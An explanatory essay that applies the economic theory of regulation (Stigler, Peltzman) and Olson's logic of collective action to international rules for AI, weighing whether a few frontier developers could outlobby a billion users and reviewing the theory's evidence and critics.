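# The economic theory of regulation applied to international rules for AI

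## Why a few firms can outweigh many users

The economic theory of regulation holds that politicians supply government rules to the groups that offer them the most support, and it explains each rule by who gains from it and who loses. The American economist George Stigler set the theory out in 1971, and Sam Peltzman generalised it in 1976. Its best-known prediction is that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will usually do better than a large group whose members each have a little. Economists developed the theory by studying domestic industries such as trucking, railways and electricity. Governments are now writing rules for artificial intelligence, partly together, and a handful of companies build the most capable systems. The theory seems to fit these conditions, though whether it does depends on the details of the argument.

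### Two views of what rules are for

Regulation means government rules that limit what firms may do, such as rules on prices, entry into a trade, product safety and pollution. One theory is that these rules correct market failures, and a rival theory is that they serve whoever sought them. A market failure is a case where open competition gives a bad result, as when a factory pollutes a river without paying for the damage.

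For much of the twentieth century, most economists assumed that regulators served the public. Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, trace this view to the British economist Cecil Pigou and describe the regulator it imagines as a "benevolent planner". In 1962 Stigler and Claire Friedland studied the regulation of American electricity companies and found no evidence that it had lowered prices for consumers. This raised the question of why regulation exists and lasts if it fails at the job that justified it. For the next decade or so, the dominant answer in research was that producers obtain the rules and use them much as a cartel would, to keep prices up and competitors out.

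In the economic theory of regulation, a rent is income above what a firm would earn under open competition. Capture occurs when a regulated industry, through its own efforts, gets rules or regulators to serve it at the public's expense. A safety rule that happens to help a large company is not capture if the company did nothing to bring it about, and neither is a rule the company lobbied for if the public also gains from it.

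Neither view explained actual cases well on its own, since a rule can correct a market failure and also create rents for existing firms. Peltzman (1981), in *Current Developments in the Economics of Regulation*, describes a study of American paper mills by Leone and Jackson. Pollution control is a textbook remedy for a market failure, and it is costly for paper mills, yet members of Congress from districts with large mills did not oppose tighter limits. Leone and Jackson attributed this to the limits costing new mills more than existing ones. Given a little growth in demand, owners of existing mills would have capital gains of roughly $200 million and losses of about one per cent of that.

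The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated American railways and trucking, made railways keep capacity they did not need, at great cost to their owners and to the benefit of a few shippers. An agency captured by the railways would be unlikely to do this, so the case counts against the theory that industries capture their regulators.

Cases like these leave open how much each side gets, and why. The explanation starts with a group's ability to act at all. The economist Mancur Olson explained that ability in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), six years before Stigler's article, and Stigler borrowed the result.

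### The companies and the rules in question

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are only a few, though the exact number depends on where one draws the line. TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* ("Four people in power, four fates"), a survey from August 2026, names four American leaders: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which has merged with the rocket company SpaceX. By late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, described the frontier as a race between two companies, each worth more than a trillion dollars. Including Chinese developers such as DeepSeek would lengthen the list.

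International rules for AI can take several forms, and the forms differ in who writes the text and who has to obey it.

- A treaty, which governments negotiate and which binds those that ratify it.
- A committee of regulators, in which officials from national agencies agree on a common standard and then go home and write it into their own rules.
- A standards body, which publishes technical tests or specifications. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's DeepMind laboratory, has proposed one that would test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders have endorsed the idea, according to Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*
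- A summit pledge, in which governments or companies sign a public promise that no court enforces.
- One jurisdiction's law, which firms follow elsewhere because they want to sell there and find it cheaper to run one set of practices than two.

Laws of the last kind often use computing power to define which models they cover. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), European Union law sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. The threshold determines how many companies a rule covers, and so how many have a reason to fight over it.

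### Olson's argument

Olson argued that people who share an interest may not act on it as a group, even when they are all rational, agree on what to do, and would all be better off if the group acted. Earlier writers on politics had tended to assume that such a group would act on its interest much as one person would.

The trouble is that groups usually seek collective goods, which are benefits that nobody can feasibly withhold from one member of the group once another member has them. A tariff on imported steel lets every domestic steelmaker charge more. A steelmaker that benefits without having contributed to the campaign for the tariff is a free rider. A good is collective only for a particular group. The same tariff hurts steel buyers, for whom its repeal would be a collective good.

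Olson reached this conclusion by comparing lobbying with competitive markets. All the firms in a competitive industry would like a higher price, but each gains by selling a little more at the current price, and when they all do so the price falls. A firm that held back for the good of the industry would lose sales without affecting the price, because its output is too small. Similarly, one firm's dues to the industry's lobby will not decide whether a campaign succeeds, and if it does, the firm benefits whether or not it paid.

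A sensible member who expects the others to stop contributing if he does has a reason to continue, but only if they would notice. In a large organisation, one missing contribution doesn't perceptibly add to anyone else's burden, so nobody reacts to it, and the member knows this. Olson's best evidence is taxation. A state can appeal to patriotism and often to a shared language or religion, and it supplies law and order that everyone needs. Even so, no major state in modern history has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions.

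None of this rules out action by small groups, and the condition under which they will act is simple. Write V for the value of the benefit to the whole group, F for the fraction of it that goes to one member, and C for the full cost of obtaining it. The member's own gain is F × V. It does better to pay the entire bill than to go without if

F × V > C, which is the same as F > C / V.

One member will pay the whole cost, even if the others free ride, when its own share of the group's gain exceeds that cost.

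The member keeps buying until its own share of the additional group gain no longer covers the additional cost. Because it ignores the gains to the others, it buys less than would be best for the group. Once the member with the most to gain has bought what it wants, the smaller members have no reason to add anything. Olson called this a "surprising tendency for the 'exploitation' of the great by the small".

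### An invented example

The figures that follow are made up. Suppose that a rule on AI raises prices, which moves $2 billion a year from one billion users to five developers of equal size. A campaign to obtain the rule would cost $100 million, and so would a campaign to stop it.

| | Five developers | One billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Total at stake each year | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| At stake for each member | $400 million | $2 |
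| One member's fraction of the total (F) | 1/5 | 1/1,000,000,000 |
| Campaign cost over total stake (C / V) | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| Would one member pay alone? | Yes | No |

The two sides have the same total stake and face the same campaign cost, but the stake is divided among far more users than developers. If the users split the bill, each would pay ten cents to save two dollars, a return of twenty to one, and developers splitting theirs would get the same return. A developer that paid for the whole campaign itself would still get its money back four times over in the first year. A user would not even read the proposal, because the time it takes is worth more than $2. Peltzman, writing in ProMarket fifty years after Stigler's article, borrows Anthony Downs's term "rationally ignorant" for such users, who do not know what to ask for and would gain too little to justify finding out.

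A gain or cost is concentrated when a few parties each have a large share of it, and diffuse when many parties each have a small share. In the example, the gain is concentrated and the cost is diffuse.

If the developers share the gain equally, the condition F > C / V holds only when there are fewer than twenty of them. With twenty, each gains $100 million, which is what the campaign costs, and with more than twenty, no company would pay for it alone. The limit is higher if the campaign costs less or the total gain is larger.

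The assumption that users share the cost equally is also a strong one, and dropping it can help the users' side. Suppose that one of the billion users is a large software company that builds its products on these models and bears a tenth of the cost. It would lose $200 million a year and would pay for the whole opposing campaign by itself. Olson argues more generally that groups with very unequal members are more likely to get what they want than equal groups of the same size. This qualification matters for AI because the users include some very big businesses, which a simple count of users doesn't show.

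### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson classified groups by whether any member has reason to pay the full cost of a shared benefit alone, and by whether members notice if others contribute. He called a group privileged if it has at least one such member. The five developers are a privileged group in which every member has reason to pay the full cost alone.

Even if each firm would gain by paying for the campaign alone, they may all wait, each hoping that another will pay. Olson admits this possibility in a footnote but doubts that they would all keep making that mistake forever. His doubt seems fair when the campaign returns four times its cost in a year.

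In an intermediate group, no member gains enough to pay for the benefit alone, but the group is small enough for each member to notice whether another is contributing. In the invented example, thirty equal developers would each gain about $67 million. None would fund a $100 million campaign alone, though any two together would profit from one. They would need to agree on how to split the cost, and any of them may hold out for a smaller share. Olson thought that no general theory could predict whether such a group would obtain the benefit.

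The billion users form a latent group, one so large that no member's contribution noticeably affects any other member. The theory makes the definite prediction that such a group will not act without some additional incentive, however much its members would gain by acting together.

As a group grows, each member's fraction of the gain shrinks, and it becomes less likely that two or three members together gain enough to cover the cost. The cost of organising also rises, because somebody has to find the members, get them to agree on shares and keep an office running before the group has won anything.

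Olson also points out that competing companies want fewer rivals in their market but more members in their lobby. A rival takes sales they could have made at the higher price, while a new lobby member shares the cost of the campaign without reducing what the others gain. The five developers would therefore welcome a sixth contributor to their campaign but not a sixth seller in their market. Companies also find it easier to cooperate on lobbying than on prices. A price agreement fails if one big firm stays out and undercuts the rest, but a campaign for a rule can succeed even if some of the industry doesn't take part.

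The book's American evidence fits this argument, though it is old. In an official index of lobbying organisations for the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 represented business, excluding Native American tribes. Trade associations were often small. Of 421 in metal products, 153 had fewer than twenty members. In almost half of all trade associations, a handful of members bore nearly 50 per cent of the cost, as one would expect if the largest member pays and the rest free-ride. These figures measure which groups organise, but not whether they get the policies they want.

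Olson thought that individual industries do get the tariffs or tax loopholes they seek, but that business as a whole is less effective because it is a latent group, one so large that its members have little incentive to contribute to a shared cause. The National Association of Manufacturers, which claimed to speak for industry in general, drew about half its money from 5 per cent of its members. It spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics and still failed to stop laws that it opposed. A single industry is powerful on a question that concerns it alone, because no one else takes part. It is weaker on questions that divide the country, where it faces unions and other large organisations. If the same holds for AI, developers would have their best chance of winning on the technical details of a testing rule, and a much poorer chance in an open fight over, say, who should pay when AI replaces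 workers.

### How large groups organise anyway

The theory has to explain why large lobbies exist. Olson's explanation is the selective incentive, a reward or penalty that each member receives depending on whether they contribute. The benefit the group campaigns for cannot serve as a selective incentive because it goes to everyone. The incentive must also be worth more to the member than the dues.

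Trade unions were built on penalties for workers who did not join. American unions became stable and strong once they turned from politics to bargaining with employers, who could require their workers to join. Political influence came later, as a by-product of an organisation that existed for another reason.

The American Medical Association relied more on rewards. It helped members defend themselves against malpractice suits, and a doctor it had expelled could have trouble finding colleagues to testify for him or an insurer to cover him. It also published a journal that 89 per cent of doctors in a Michigan survey received. Fewer than 30 per cent read any medical literature beyond that journal and those of the state societies. Doctors joined for these benefits, and their dues paid for the lobbying. University professors, whose scholarly journals come from separate learned societies, never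 built a comparable lobby.

Governments can also create a lobby. From 1914 the US federal government shared with the states the cost of county agents, who taught farmers better methods. Many states would send an agent only to a county where farmers had formed an association to receive one. Those associations joined to form the American Farm Bureau Federation, which became the largest farm organisation in the country.

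AI users currently have no obvious counterpart to any of this. On Olson's account, an association of users could not sustain itself by campaigning alone. It would need something to sell that only members could buy, a government willing to fund it, or a few large business customers with enough at stake to pay for work that also benefits everyone else.

### The case against the size argument

Many scholars think Olson claimed too much. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, report that Russell Hardin summarized Olson's book as "large groups will fail; small groups may succeed", and they argue that close technical analysis does not support this claim. Much depends on jointness of supply, which is whether a benefit costs more to provide to more people. Often it does not, as when blocking a bad rule costs the same whether the rule would have hurt a thousand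 people or a billion. A larger group is also more likely to contain a few members rich enough or angry enough to block the rule.

*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) uses a mathematical model to challenge the view that small groups have the advantage. Esteban and Ray accept that people in larger groups each do less, but they point out that a group's total effort decides the contest, and many small efforts can exceed a few large ones. They quote the older view from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who argued that if a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives the thousand francs to one man, he will fight hard, they will resist weakly, and he will probably win. Esteban and Ray question whether the thousand people's combined resistance is really less than the one man's effort.

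In the model, several groups compete, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A member's reward has one part that everyone in the group enjoys in full, however large the group is, and another that members must divide. Each extra unit of effort costs a member more than the last. The key quantity, α, is the percentage by which the cost of one more unit rises when the member's effort rises by one per cent.

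A large group is at its greatest disadvantage when members must divide the whole prize among themselves, because doubling the membership then halves each share. If α is 1, each member responds by halving their effort, so the group's total effort stays the same and its size does not matter. If α is above 1, each member's effort falls by less than half, and the larger group is more likely to win. If α is below 1, effort falls by more than half, and the smaller group is more likely to win, as Olson said.

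Any undivided part of the prize shifts the balance towards large groups. With θ for the undivided part as a fraction of what a member expects to receive, the larger group has at least as good a chance whenever

θ ≥ 1 − α.

If α is 0.5, for example, it is enough for half of the reward to be undivided. Olson's conclusion holds for groups of every size only when the prize is wholly divisible and effort never gets harder, so that α and θ are both zero. Esteban and Ray consider that case unrealistic. They also point out that rulers have always tried to divide their opponents, which would be a strange policy if small groups fought better, and that people who want public money usually appeal to some broad category, whereas Olson's view implies that the very poorest should form their own lobby to shut out the slightly less poor.

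The mathematics is sound and refutes the claim that small groups always win, but how much it helps the case for AI users is less clear. Effort quickly becomes harder to increase when people contribute time, since a day has only 24 hours. This is much less true when they contribute money, and hardly true at all for a company that can borrow freely. Esteban and Ray acknowledge that in fights over tariffs or tax cuts, rich groups use money in place of personal effort, their condition is less likely to hold, and the lobbies "tend to be narrow and small". A developer worth a trillion dollars that spends $100 million on a campaign is about as close as one can get to the extreme case in which Olson's argument holds.

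The objection seems strongest for users. They would contribute time, and a higher price hurts each of them equally however many there are, so their stake is not divided among them. But the model assumes that the first moment of effort is no burden, which means that every member of every group does at least a little. One minute from each of a billion users would come to some 1,900 years of work, which no lobby could match. In practice, a user has to learn that the proposal exists, work out what it would do and find someone to complain to, and almost nobody does all that over $2. The model also leaves out the cost of building an organisation, which was one of the main reasons for expecting large groups to fail. The disagreement therefore depends on whether an ordinary member makes a small effort or none. None seems the better guess when the stake is $2, but not when the person expects to lose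 a job.

Even when a large group wins, each member may gain little. Esteban and Ray prove that when the prize is wholly divisible, members of larger groups end up with less each than members of smaller ones, whatever their chances of winning.

Experiments and field studies further complicate the claim that small groups organize more easily than large ones. In the laboratory experiments of *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, groups of up to 100 people provided a shared benefit about as well as small groups did, although each person's contribution made almost no difference. Pure self-interest does not easily explain this result. But people in a laboratory already know what is at stake and have already turned up, and a group of 100 is far smaller than a billion users. *Group Size and Collective Action*, a study of 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that guard their own forests, found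 that medium-sized villages did better than small or large ones. A likely reason the small villages had trouble is that guarding a forest has a minimum cost, which a few households struggle to meet but frontier developers can.

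## What industries ask of governments

Olson's argument explains which groups can act together, but not what they would ask a government for. George Stigler took up that question in 1971 in *The theory of economic regulation*. He began with the lawful power to coerce, the one resource that a government has and even its most powerful citizens lack. A government can collect taxes and decide what firms may make, sell or carry, whether they agree or not. An industry that gains some control over this power can use it to raise its profits.

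George Stigler's central claim was that an industry "as a rule" acquires the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought exceptions, such as the heavy American taxes on whiskey and playing cards, were rare.

### Four favours

The most obvious favour an industry can ask for is money. By 1968 American airlines had collected $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies, which they received even if they carried no mail. Universities and colleges were getting more than $3 billion a year in federal funds. But a subsidy attracts newcomers, and each recipient's share shrinks unless the industry can find an acceptable way to limit who qualifies. Stigler expected this to happen to the leading universities, which could not stop other colleges from applying for research money.

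Entry control avoids that problem, and Stigler hypothesized that every industry with enough political power to use the state will seek it. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not admitted any new long-distance carriers since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate motor carriers, most of them truckers, fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 16,003 in 1967, although the freight they hauled grew immensely and newcomers filed more than 5,000 applications a year. A rule can also let new firms in but slow their growth. For example, new savings and loan companies could not pay depositors more than the prevailing local rate, so they had little to attract customers with.

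Stigler also wrote that federal deposit insurance had cut the rate at which new banks opened by 60 per cent. The figure came from the doctoral research of his student Sam Peltzman. Stigler had resisted it, believing at the time that regulation mostly had no effect. In a recollection quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, Peltzman says Stigler read the first results and told him to come back in six months "with the right answer". Peltzman never found a different answer, and Stigler eventually relented.

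An industry may also want rules about other industries' products. Butter producers would like the government to suppress margarine, a substitute for butter, and to encourage bread, which people eat with butter. Airlines lobbied for airport subsidies. Building unions used local building codes to keep out labour-saving materials.

The last favour is price-fixing. An industry may need it even when new firms cannot enter, because existing firms can still compete with one another. A licensed trucking company could keep adding trucks, so limiting the number of licences did not by itself keep freight rates high.

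Some industries would gain little from asking governments to limit competition. Nobody could enforce a limit on the number of domestic servants, and a bus company that got rid of rival bus lines would still compete with neighbours who share a car.

### Why oil refiners preferred quotas to cash

From 1959 the US government restricted imports of foreign oil and gave refiners quotas, or rights to import a set amount. Stigler estimated that this cost consumers $5 billion a year or more, and he reckoned that the industry, which had lobbied for the quotas, would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. A powerful industry could surely have asked for the cash instead.

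Stigler argued that refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refiner. If fifty equal refiners split $2.5 billion, each gets $50 million. If the payments tempt fifty more companies to build refineries, each share falls to $25 million, and companies keep entering until a refinery earns no more than any other business. An industry will prefer cash only if its output cannot easily expand. Oil well owners met this condition because nobody can make new oil-bearing land, and Stigler thought they would have accepted a tariff or a cash payment just as gladly.

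The argument is clever but has a gap. A government could pay cash only to firms already in business on a certain date, so the money would not attract new firms. Stigler also rejected the simpler explanation that consumers notice a tax but cannot tell what a quota costs them, which is odd because his own account of voters relies on that kind of ignorance.

The official reason for the quotas was national defence. Stigler said this would get a laugh at the Petroleum Club, and pointed out that a tariff would also have protected domestic producers but left the profits with the Treasury. Resources' *Continuity and Change in Oil Import Policy* records that a cabinet task force recommended such a tariff in 1970. The government instead kept the quotas, loosened them over time, and suspended them in April 1973. The Arab oil embargo began six months later, so the worry about foreign supplies had more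 basis than Stigler suggested.

### Why politicians agree

Stigler was sure that an informed public voting directly on the oil quotas would have rejected them. The quotas survived because political decisions work differently from purchases. A traveller who prefers trains to planes can express that preference by buying train tickets as often as he likes, and people who never travel take no part. A vote on whether to subsidise railways or airlines would have to involve everybody at once, including those with no interest in the matter. Holding a vote on every such question would be hugely expensive, so voters choose representatives every few years and leave the details to them.

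Each election settles many issues at once, so a voter has little reason to study any one of them. Policy reflects strong preferences, including those of minorities, but not slight ones, even when most people share them.

Stigler imagined a representative who refuses the requests of ten large industries. Each industry has so much at stake that it will work to elect someone more obliging. The representative can't make up the loss by appealing to people who oppose oil quotas, farm subsidies or unnecessary navy shipyards, since few of them will change their vote over the issue.

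Parties need votes and resources all the time, not only during campaigns, and an industry can offer donations, volunteers and jobs for party workers. Stigler guessed that much of the payment to leading legislators is made outside politics. He suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because every company needs a lawyer and can reward a politician by sending business to his firm, whereas it would have to bribe a politician who was a doctor. Competition between parties limits what the party in power can charge for its favours, because its opponents can offer to supply them for less.

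This part of the paper is mostly conjecture, as Stigler partly admitted. He wrote that economics had no satisfactory theory of group behaviour and that he could offer only plausible guesses, for example that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign. He also treated legislators and regulatory agency officials as a single seller, although only the legislators have to win elections.

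### What the industry has to give up

An industry that goes to the government does not get everything a cartel would want. Stigler described three limits.

Small firms have more influence in politics than their sales would suggest, whereas in an open market a firm's influence depends on its output. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day, and the percentage fell with each larger size class, to 3.8 per cent for the largest. Stigler expected this pattern in industries with many firms, so it may not tell us much about an industry with only five.

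Any public process brings hearings, reviews and delays, which cost money. Stigler cited an estimate that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 per cent more than gas sold within a state, because the Federal Power Commission had to review the interstate sales.

Powerful outsiders also influence how an industry is regulated. Television companies would have earned more if the government had put more channels in big cities, but many smaller towns wanted stations and got them. Railways that wanted to close an unprofitable line faced opposition from the communities along it.

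### The evidence from trucks

Stigler's best evidence came from weight limits on trucks. Trucks began taking freight from the railways around 1930, and by the early 1930s every state limited their size and weight. The railways' influence was clear in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and so did not compete with the train, but only 7,000 if it served two or more.

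For the country as a whole, Stigler tested whether three facts about a state could predict its weight limit:

limit = a + b × (farm trucks) + c × (length of rail haul) + d × (good roads)

Farm trucks are measured per 1,000 agricultural workers and represent the farm lobby's interest in heavy vehicles. The length of rail haul is the average distance that freight travelled by train. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so railways with long hauls had less reason to object to them. Good roads are measured as the percentage of state highways with a high-quality surface, which heavy trucks were less likely to ruin.

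| | Four-wheel trucks | Six-wheel trucks |
|---|---|---|
| States in the sample | 48 | 46 |
| Extra pounds allowed per 100 more farm trucks | 3,360 | 4,370 |
| Extra pounds allowed per 100 more miles of rail haul | 2,870 | 7,880 |
| Extra pounds allowed per 10 points more of good road | 2,641 | 2,528 |
| Share of the variation explained (R-squared) | 0.502 | 0.243 |

All the effects go in the direction Stigler expected. For four-wheel trucks, the three variables account for half of the differences between states, a respectable result for such simple data. The result for six-wheel trucks is weaker. Stigler called all three variables statistically significant, but the estimate for roads in the six-wheel sample is only 1.15 times its standard error, and the usual threshold is about two.

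The pattern may also have an explanation other than industry influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, report the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's suggestion that long rail hauls may simply indicate a thinly populated state. Goods travel further there and a heavy truck endangers fewer people, so a government that cared only about the public would also allow heavier trucks. The roads variable fits a public-spirited government just as well, since Stigler included it to represent the public's concern about damage to highways.

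Even if Stigler was right about the railways, the weight limits regulated the truckers, who lost. The limits are an example of an industry getting rules imposed on a substitute. They do not show the paper's main claim, that industries acquire their own regulation.

### The evidence from licences

Occupational licensing keeps newcomers out of the trade that wanted it. George Stigler recorded the year in which each state first regulated entry to each of eleven occupations, including beauticians, barbers, lawyers and vets. He expected states to regulate an occupation earlier where it made up more of the workforce, and so had more votes, and where more of its members lived in big cities, which made them easier to organise.

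This gave him 22 estimates, two for each occupation. He counted nine as statistically significant, all with the expected sign. Some of the other 13 had the wrong sign. The share of variation explained ranged from 33 per cent for vets to less than 1 per cent for embalmers. Stigler wrote that the results "are not robust". He partly blamed the data, with good reason, since he used the number of barbers in 1930 to explain licensing laws that fourteen states already had by 1910.

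The licensing of vets supports the theory rather well. Vets were the only occupation on the list with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with a lot of livestock licensed vets later, as one would expect if organised customers resist paying more. For occupations in general, though, Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states may have licensed the large, urban ones early because the public had more need of protection from bad practitioners.

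Stigler then compared ten licensed professions with others that states licensed only in part or not at all, using figures for 1960.

| | Licensed | Partly licensed | Unlicensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Dentists, lawyers, nurses | Accountants, engineers | College teachers, scientists |
| Average income | $8,741 | $6,550 | $5,768 |
| Share who are employees | 39.7% | 94.7% | 88.5% |

The licensed professions earned about 50% more than the unlicensed ones. The theory predicts both that high earners will seek licences, because they have more to gain, and that licences will raise earnings. Figures from a single year can't separate the two effects, and Stigler assumed that the licensed professions had earned more all along. Their members were also much less likely to work for an employer, and employers would have had a reason to oppose licensing. Neither the size of a profession nor the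 share of its members in cities made a difference. Stigler concluded that the comparison added "a modicum" of support for the theory.

### Why a state cannot regulate part of a market

One argument in Stigler's comparison of professions has had less attention than the rest of the paper but matters more for international rules. College teachers, engineers, scientists and accountants all worked in national markets, and none of them were fully licensed by the states. Stigler thought they could not have gained much from licensing. If the junior business executives of one state organised and pushed their salaries above the competitive level, employers would recruit in other states or move there. The high salaries would also attract executives from elsewhere, and the state would find it hard to keep them out.

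Put generally, a government can raise the incomes of the sellers under its authority only if it covers most of the market in which they sell, or can stop buyers and sellers from crossing its borders. Stigler gave no formula, but a standard one from economics shows how fast the power disappears. Write *s* for the government's share of the market, *e* for the percentage by which all buyers together cut their purchases when the price rises by one per cent, and *g* for the percentage by which outside sellers expand. The percentage of sales that the inside sellers lose is then

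[e + (1 − s) × g] / s.

With made-up values of 1 for *e* and 2 for *g*, sellers under a government that covers the whole market lose 1 per cent of their sales for each 1 per cent rise in price. If the government covers half the market, they lose 4 per cent. If it covers a fiftieth, roughly the share of an average American state, the formula gives 148 per cent, so the sellers would lose all their sales before the price had risen by 1 per cent. For a product that companies sell all over the world, a national government may be in much the same position as an American state.

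Stigler's evidence for this is thin, though his logic is sounder. Nearly all the people in his national-market professions were employees, so opposition from employers would explain the lack of licences equally well. States did license nurses, although about 91 per cent of them were employees, and a hospital cannot easily use nurses who live in another state. That favours Stigler's explanation, but nurses are only one profession.

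### What the critics say

Carrigan and Coglianese think that Stigler's paper overclaims. Businesses often fight costly regulation and lose, which could hardly happen if regulation served them "as a rule". Within a decade or so of the paper, the United States had removed much of the entry and price regulation from airlines, trucking, natural gas and telecommunications, and had adopted many consumer and environmental rules that industry opposed. Stigler did not foresee either change. Carrigan and Coglianese also note that he was more careful elsewhere in the paper, where he wrote that not every large industry gets what it wants.

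In a ProMarket article, Coglianese lists four scholars who had described industries bending regulation to their own ends before Stigler did. Stigler added an economic explanation of why it happens.

Stigler wrote in 1975 that researchers should deduce a policy's true purpose from its actual effects. In the collection edited by Lancieri and colleagues, Carpenter calls this a logical mistake, because a rule can help large old firms without anyone having designed it to. For example, a drug agency that wants only to protect patients may have seen dozens of applications from established companies and none from a newcomer. It is then less certain about the newcomer and takes longer to decide, so the established companies get quicker approvals, which looks like favouritism. Carpenter and his colleagues found that a model of this kind fits the behaviour of the US Food and Drug Administration far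 better than Stigler's theory does. The companies that stood to gain most from the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 had fought hard against both.

A match between what an industry wanted and what an agency did is not enough to prove capture, because the match could have several causes. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Carpenter describes the field's standards of evidence as "rather low" for this reason. A researcher also needs evidence of what the companies did to get the rule.

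Peltzman reported in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that Stigler and Friedland had entered a variable wrongly in their 1962 study of electricity prices, which had prompted Stigler's inquiry into regulation. With the error corrected, the same data imply that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter, although the estimate is still statistically weak. The best-known early evidence that regulation does nothing for consumers was therefore partly the result of a coding error, though later research has replaced both estimates.

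### Peltzman's restatement

Peltzman, who did much to develop the theory, narrowed it in ProMarket (2021) by separating the creation of regulation from its operation. Industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, as they did with the labour laws of the 1930s and the environmental and safety rules of the 1970s. Once the rules exist, the industry usually plays a prominent part in how the agency applies them. On this view, Stigler was largely right about how regulation operates but largely wrong about where it comes from.

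Peltzman explains the resistance by arguing that companies, like other organised groups, invest in learning to deal with existing institutions. Creating a new agency or abolishing an old one makes that knowledge worthless.

He saw this himself in 1971, when he worked for President Nixon's economic advisers on a plan to deregulate trucks and railways. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against it. The railways and the companies that shipped freight would have gained from more competition, but they did not lobby actively for it. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, called a meeting and explained that most members had a few truckers and a union branch in their district. Ford wanted the plan dropped, and it was. Four years later, as president, he made the same reform his economic advisers' top priority, and within five years Congress had passed everything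 on the 1971 list.

The truckers had not become fewer or poorer, but inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the government had taken over a bankrupt railway that was costing it billions. Peltzman concludes that existing arrangements are very hard to change until they become too expensive to keep, and can then change whether or not the industry wants it. He concedes that economists still lack a good theory of when regulation begins and ends.

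Peltzman's version of the theory is easier to defend than Stigler's, but it predicts less. Stigler said that the industry would win, whereas Peltzman says only that officials will take it seriously, along with any other group that manages to organise. A more precise prediction requires knowing how much a politician will give to each side.

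## How much politicians give, and to whom

A politician who can take money from some people and give it to others has to decide how many people to favour and how much to give them. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, derived both decisions from the single assumption that the politician wants the widest possible margin of support over opposition. He first turned Stigler's verbal argument into mathematics, then built a simpler model in which the politician sets a product's price.

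### Supporters minus opponents

The first model defines net support, M, as

M = n·f − (N − n)·h.

A measure benefits n of the N potential voters, and the other N − n pay for it. The probability that a winner will support the politician, minus the probability that the winner will oppose him, is f. The probability that a loser will oppose him, minus the probability that the loser will support him, is h. The politician's net gain in votes is M = nf − (N − n)h. If a measure benefits 100 out of 10,000 voters, f is 0.9 and h is 0.005, then M is 90 − 49.5, or about 40 votes, even though the losers outnumber the winners by 99 to 1.

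Neither probability is fixed. A winner is more likely to support the politician when the winner's own net gain, g, is larger:

g = [T − K − C(n)] / n.

- T is the total amount that the measure transfers to the winners.
- K is what the winners spend on campaigns and lobbying to soften the opposition.
- C(n) is the cost of organising n winners.

Each of the N − n losers has wealth B and pays a share t of it, so together they pay T = t·B·(N − n). The payment may be a tax or the higher prices that a rule causes. Opposition, h, rises with t and falls with z = K / (N − n), the amount the winners spend on persuading each loser.

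Suppose that the politician considers moving one more person from the losing side to the winning side. This adds a supporter and removes an opponent, which is worth f + h. It also costs money. The new winner takes a share g, stops paying t·B and has to be organised, though nobody needs to spend z on persuading that person any more. Write C′ for the cost of organising one more person, and f′ for the support that one more dollar would buy from the existing winners. Peltzman's definitions imply that the politician stops adding winners when

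f + h = f′ × (g + t·B + C′ − z).

The left side is the support that the last new winner brings, and the right side is the support the same money would have bought from the existing winners.

If people often fail to notice what a measure gives them, a politician does better to give large gains to a few people, because modest gains win few votes. A small charge on a great many people provokes little opposition if they also tend not to notice it. When the losers become better at opposing the measure, the politician responds by sparing some of them the cost.

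Stigler thought that the cost of organising also keeps the winning group small, but Peltzman found that it does not necessarily do so. When organising costs more, the winners have less left to spend on persuading the losers, which is a reason to enlarge the winning group so that there are fewer losers to persuade. The theory alone does not establish whether this effect is stronger than the one Stigler described.

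The winners also get less money than the political process could raise for them. A higher rate t shrinks what there is to tax, because people buy less of a product when its price rises, so at some rate the total transfer reaches a peak. Just below the peak, a further increase brings in almost nothing but still angers the losers. The politician therefore stops earlier, where

f′ = h′ / (B + t·B′).

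Here h′ is the opposition that a slightly higher rate provokes from each loser, and B′ is the resulting change in taxable wealth, which is negative. The denominator is the extra money that the higher rate raises from each loser. It is zero where revenue peaks, so raising one more dollar for the winners there would provoke unlimited opposition.

### Setting a price

Peltzman then applied the idea to an industry in which the government controls both prices and entry. He expressed the politician's net support as a majority function, M(p, π), where p is the price that users pay and π is the profit that firms earn. Support falls as the price rises and grows as profit rises, and each further gain to users or firms adds less support than the one before.

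The politician cannot choose price and profit separately, because profit depends on the price and on the cost of production, c. Peltzman wrote this as π = f(p, c), using f for the profit formula and no longer for a probability. The politician's problem is to make M(p, π) as large as possible among the combinations that this formula allows. The solution satisfies

M_π = −M_p / f_p.

A subscript marks the effect of a small change, so M_π is the support gained from one more dollar of profit. On the right, −M_p is the support gained by cutting the price by one unit, and f_p is the profit the firms lose from that cut, so the ratio is the support gained per dollar of profit given up. A dollar of profit and a price cut that costs the firms a dollar must therefore bring equal support. If the price cut brought more, the politician could gain by lowering the price, and if it brought less, by raising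 it.

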